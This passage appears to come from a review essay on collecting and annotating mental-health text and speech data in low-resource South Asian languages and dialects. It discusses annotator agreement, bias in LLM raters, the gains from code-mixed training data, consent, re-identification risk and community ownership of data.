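Atapattu, Herath and colleagues (2022) built *EmoMent*, a corpus of 2,802 Facebook posts from mental health groups in Sri Lanka and India. They searched public groups for phrases such as "I feel like ending my life", in English and in Sinhala translation. They also searched for "chest pain" and "heart pain", which a search based on diagnoses would have missed. Three Sri Lankans with master's-level training in clinical psychology, fluent in both languages, sorted the posts into categories such as sadness, suicidal thoughts and bodily complaints.

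The annotators agreed more about posts from Sri Lanka, their own country, than about posts from India. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for Sri Lankan posts and 0.74 for Indian ones. For bodily complaints, it was 0.85 and 0.66. Atapattu and colleagues attribute the gap to the annotators' better knowledge of Sri Lanka. That is plausible, but the Indian posts were also half as long (93 words on average, against 188), so the annotators had less information to judge from. Having a few Indian annotators label the same posts would have helped to separate the two explanations.

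The annotators knew Sinhala but never labelled Sinhala text, because the team machine-translated Sinhala posts into English and deleted those written in Latin letters. The guidelines also required annotators to mark posts in any language other than Sinhala or English as "irrelevant", the same label used for group rules and thank-you messages. If a Tamil or Hindi post about suicide had reached the annotators, a classifier trained on the corpus would have learned to treat it as unrelated to mental health.

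Outsiders' judgments of distress can be close to those of group members. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, had 321 Americans judge 1,198 Reddit posts from forums for groups such as veterans, mothers and non-binary people. Raters who belonged to the group had 1.18 times the odds of agreeing with the group's overall judgment. If outsiders agreed 70 per cent of the time, insiders would agree about 73 per cent of the time. Only the insiders knew which forum each post came from, so even this small difference may not come from membership. All the raters spoke English, and the gap is presumably larger between speakers of different dialects, where an outsider may not know the words.

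LLMs are a cheap substitute for annotators, but they have their own biases. When the group judged a post to show no distress or only mild distress, the open models that Aquilina and colleagues tested matched the group's rating only 31 to 44 per cent of the time, mostly because they rated the distress higher. The human outsiders overestimated and underestimated distress about equally often.

Most projects reduce disagreement to a single label. EmoMent kept a label if two of the three annotators chose it. For *BanglishDepYT*, a collection of Bengali YouTube comments (Roy, Sharif and Islam, 2026), two authors discussed each disputed comment until they agreed. They kept no record of the disputes, so nobody can tell how hard the judgments were. Aquilina and colleagues kept separate labels for each community. A dialect project could go further and publish every annotator's label with their home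 district and training. Developers should know if native speakers read *tension* as everyday worry and clinicians read it as a symptom.

A native speaker can explain what a phrase means and how strong it is, and a clinician can judge whether what it describes needs treatment, but few people can do both in Santali.

### Linking idioms to clinical terms

A lexicon lists idioms with their meanings, while an ontology also records how they relate to one another and to clinical concepts, so a phrase can have several possible meanings. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (Kandala, Kandala and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ontology in the form of a network, which links patients' expressions to related ones in the same language, to equivalents in other languages, and to the diagnostic terms they may indicate.

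An LLM would suggest the links, with a reason and a confidence score for each. Native speakers would then check the usage, clinicians the medical relevance, and anthropologists the cultural meaning. If the experts still disagreed after discussion, the network would keep both versions. The paper's example is the Hindi word *ghabraahat*, a feeling of nervousness or panic. The entry would include a note that people use the word for passing stress, and that the feeling may point to anxiety if it persists but isn't a diagnosis on its own.

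Kandala and colleagues have not tested any of this, though their paper includes an evaluation plan with a target of 0.7 for agreement between annotators. Their project would begin with a handful of major languages, and they acknowledge that it may miss tribal languages, dialects and code-mixed speech. It also relies on software to pick idioms out of the transcripts, and that software is likely to work worst where the idioms are least documented. The Bangladeshi team avoided that problem on a small scale by asking speakers directly in its workshop.

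### Whether targeted data helps

BanglishDepYT is the most relevant comparison. Roy and colleagues collected 191,000 comments, mostly from videos on mental health and related themes, and labelled 1,000 by whether the writer was expressing their own distress, without diagnosing anyone. One comment, "mon kharap valo nei keu nai", means roughly "I feel low, I'm not well, there's nobody". A standard cleaning program deleted the whole comment because it removes everything outside the Bengali script. Keeping romanised words, emoji and words such as "not" raised the F1 of a simple word-count classifier from 0.71 to 0.86 and that of BanglaBERT, a Bengali language model, from 0.84 to 0.86. Two other models didn't improve.

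The benefit looks larger in the labelled comments than it would in the whole collection, because the team chose most of those comments for having these features. More than half contain romanised Bengali, compared with 8 per cent of the whole collection.

The team also trained another Bengali model on 163,217 unlabelled comments before training it on 700 labelled ones. Its average F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.82. That is a difference of about five comments in a test set of 150, which could be chance, and the unlabelled collection included all 150. Roy and colleagues point out both problems and say the result needs a larger test.

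Extra training on code-mixed text gives uneven results elsewhere. In *Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging* (2025), it raised the score on one Spanish-English sentiment test from 0.39 to 0.57, but changed the other five scores, four of them on Hindi-English, by 0.03 or less. *Small Wins Big* (2026) found that a small model detected sarcasm in Hinglish best after training on Hinglish sarcasm. Training on Hinglish text labelled for sentiment helped much less, so data in the right language may not help if it was labelled for another task.

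For speech recognition, the gain from new recordings depends on how well the model already handles the language. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026) used just 32 minutes of transcribed speech in Baniwa, an Indigenous language of the Amazon, and reached a word error rate of 37.5 per cent, though only on single words and short phrases. But in *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026), training on up to ten hours of speech in each of seven languages that Whisper already handled brought no significant improvement, and one version got worse.

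Where speech is recorded also matters. *Advancing STT for Low-Resource Real-World Speech* (2025) improved Whisper on Swiss German by training it on similar recordings, but adding a large set of single sentences from another setting helped only slightly. Pulikodan and colleagues found that a recogniser trained on Hindi from one Indian state did better in nearby states than in distant ones. Picture descriptions from Jharkhand are therefore a useful start for a clinic there, but recordings from its own consulting rooms would probably help more.

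Hardly any of this evidence concerns patients. The closest clinical result is from the Lebanese helpline, where one model detected no high-risk callers until the team trained it on local calls. In the Facebook study, however, training on Black users' posts didn't help to predict their depression. A team should therefore check whether a small collection improves its model before paying for a large one.

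### Consent, identification and ownership

Someone who can't read a consent form can still give informed consent if researchers explain it to them. In the Ugandan study, interviewers read a translated form aloud and discussed it until they were confident that the person understood. This discussion is especially important when a friend recruited the person, since the friend may have described the study wrongly or may need the reward for recruiting.

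Removing names does little to protect people in a small community. The VAANI recordings come with the speaker's postal area, gender, languages and history of residence. Suppose 100 women in one postal area speak Ho, four of them also speak Bengali, and one of those four spent ten years in Kolkata. Those details identify her, and her neighbours would know her voice anyway. Being identified does her little harm if she is describing a photograph of a market, but it could be dangerous if she is describing her marriage and her wish to die. A mental health corpus should publish much less detail, or keep the recordings at the clinic and let developers send their tools there for testing.

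Written posts have a similar weakness, because searching for a sentence from a post may lead back to its author. Atapattu and colleagues acknowledge this and share EmoMent only on request, under a confidentiality agreement. Even so, their paper prints a long extract from a suicidal post. Roy and colleagues have made their dataset of Bengali comments public.

Individual consent doesn't settle how researchers may use data about a whole people. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood in the 1990s for what they understood to be diabetes research, and later learned that scientists had also used it to study schizophrenia. In a 2010 settlement, Arizona State University's governing board returned the samples and paid 41 members a total of $700,000.

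Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers volunteered. It licenses its data on terms it set in advance under *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings on behalf of the people who gave them, decides who may use them, and expects the benefits to return to Māori. By contrast, anyone may use the VAANI recordings, even commercially, if they credit the source.

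Under community control, a village council of older men might approve the release of women's accounts of their marriages, or block research that the women want. Each speaker should therefore be able to refuse regardless of what the council decides, and to withdraw a recording later. Withdrawal is possible only before the recording is published.

### Whether to collect at all

Some people would object that researchers should leave these speakers alone, because the risks to them are immediate while the benefits are uncertain and may go to others. If a depressed woman in a village is interviewed, a relative may overhear or the recording may leak. Her recording might train a tool that doesn't work or that her clinic never buys, and a company could use it to sell a product in the city.

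These speakers will be exposed to the tools' errors whether or not anyone records them. A helpline that installs an English-trained crisis detector will run it on every call, whatever the language, and without test data in those languages nobody will know how many callers in crisis it misses.

That reply is much stronger for testing than for training. A test of one dialect needs about 100 ill speakers, and the recordings can stay at the clinic. Even a bad result is useful, because the clinic can then refuse the tool. A training corpus may need thousands of people, whose words are shared much more widely, and it may bring little improvement. It makes sense to collect the test set first, and to record more people only if the test shows a gap that more data could plausibly close.

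The reply also fails where no tool is in use or planned, or where nobody can treat the people the study finds to be ill. A team that records someone saying she wants to die needs a clinician who speaks her language and can see her that day, and it shouldn't ask about suicidal thoughts if it can't arrange this.
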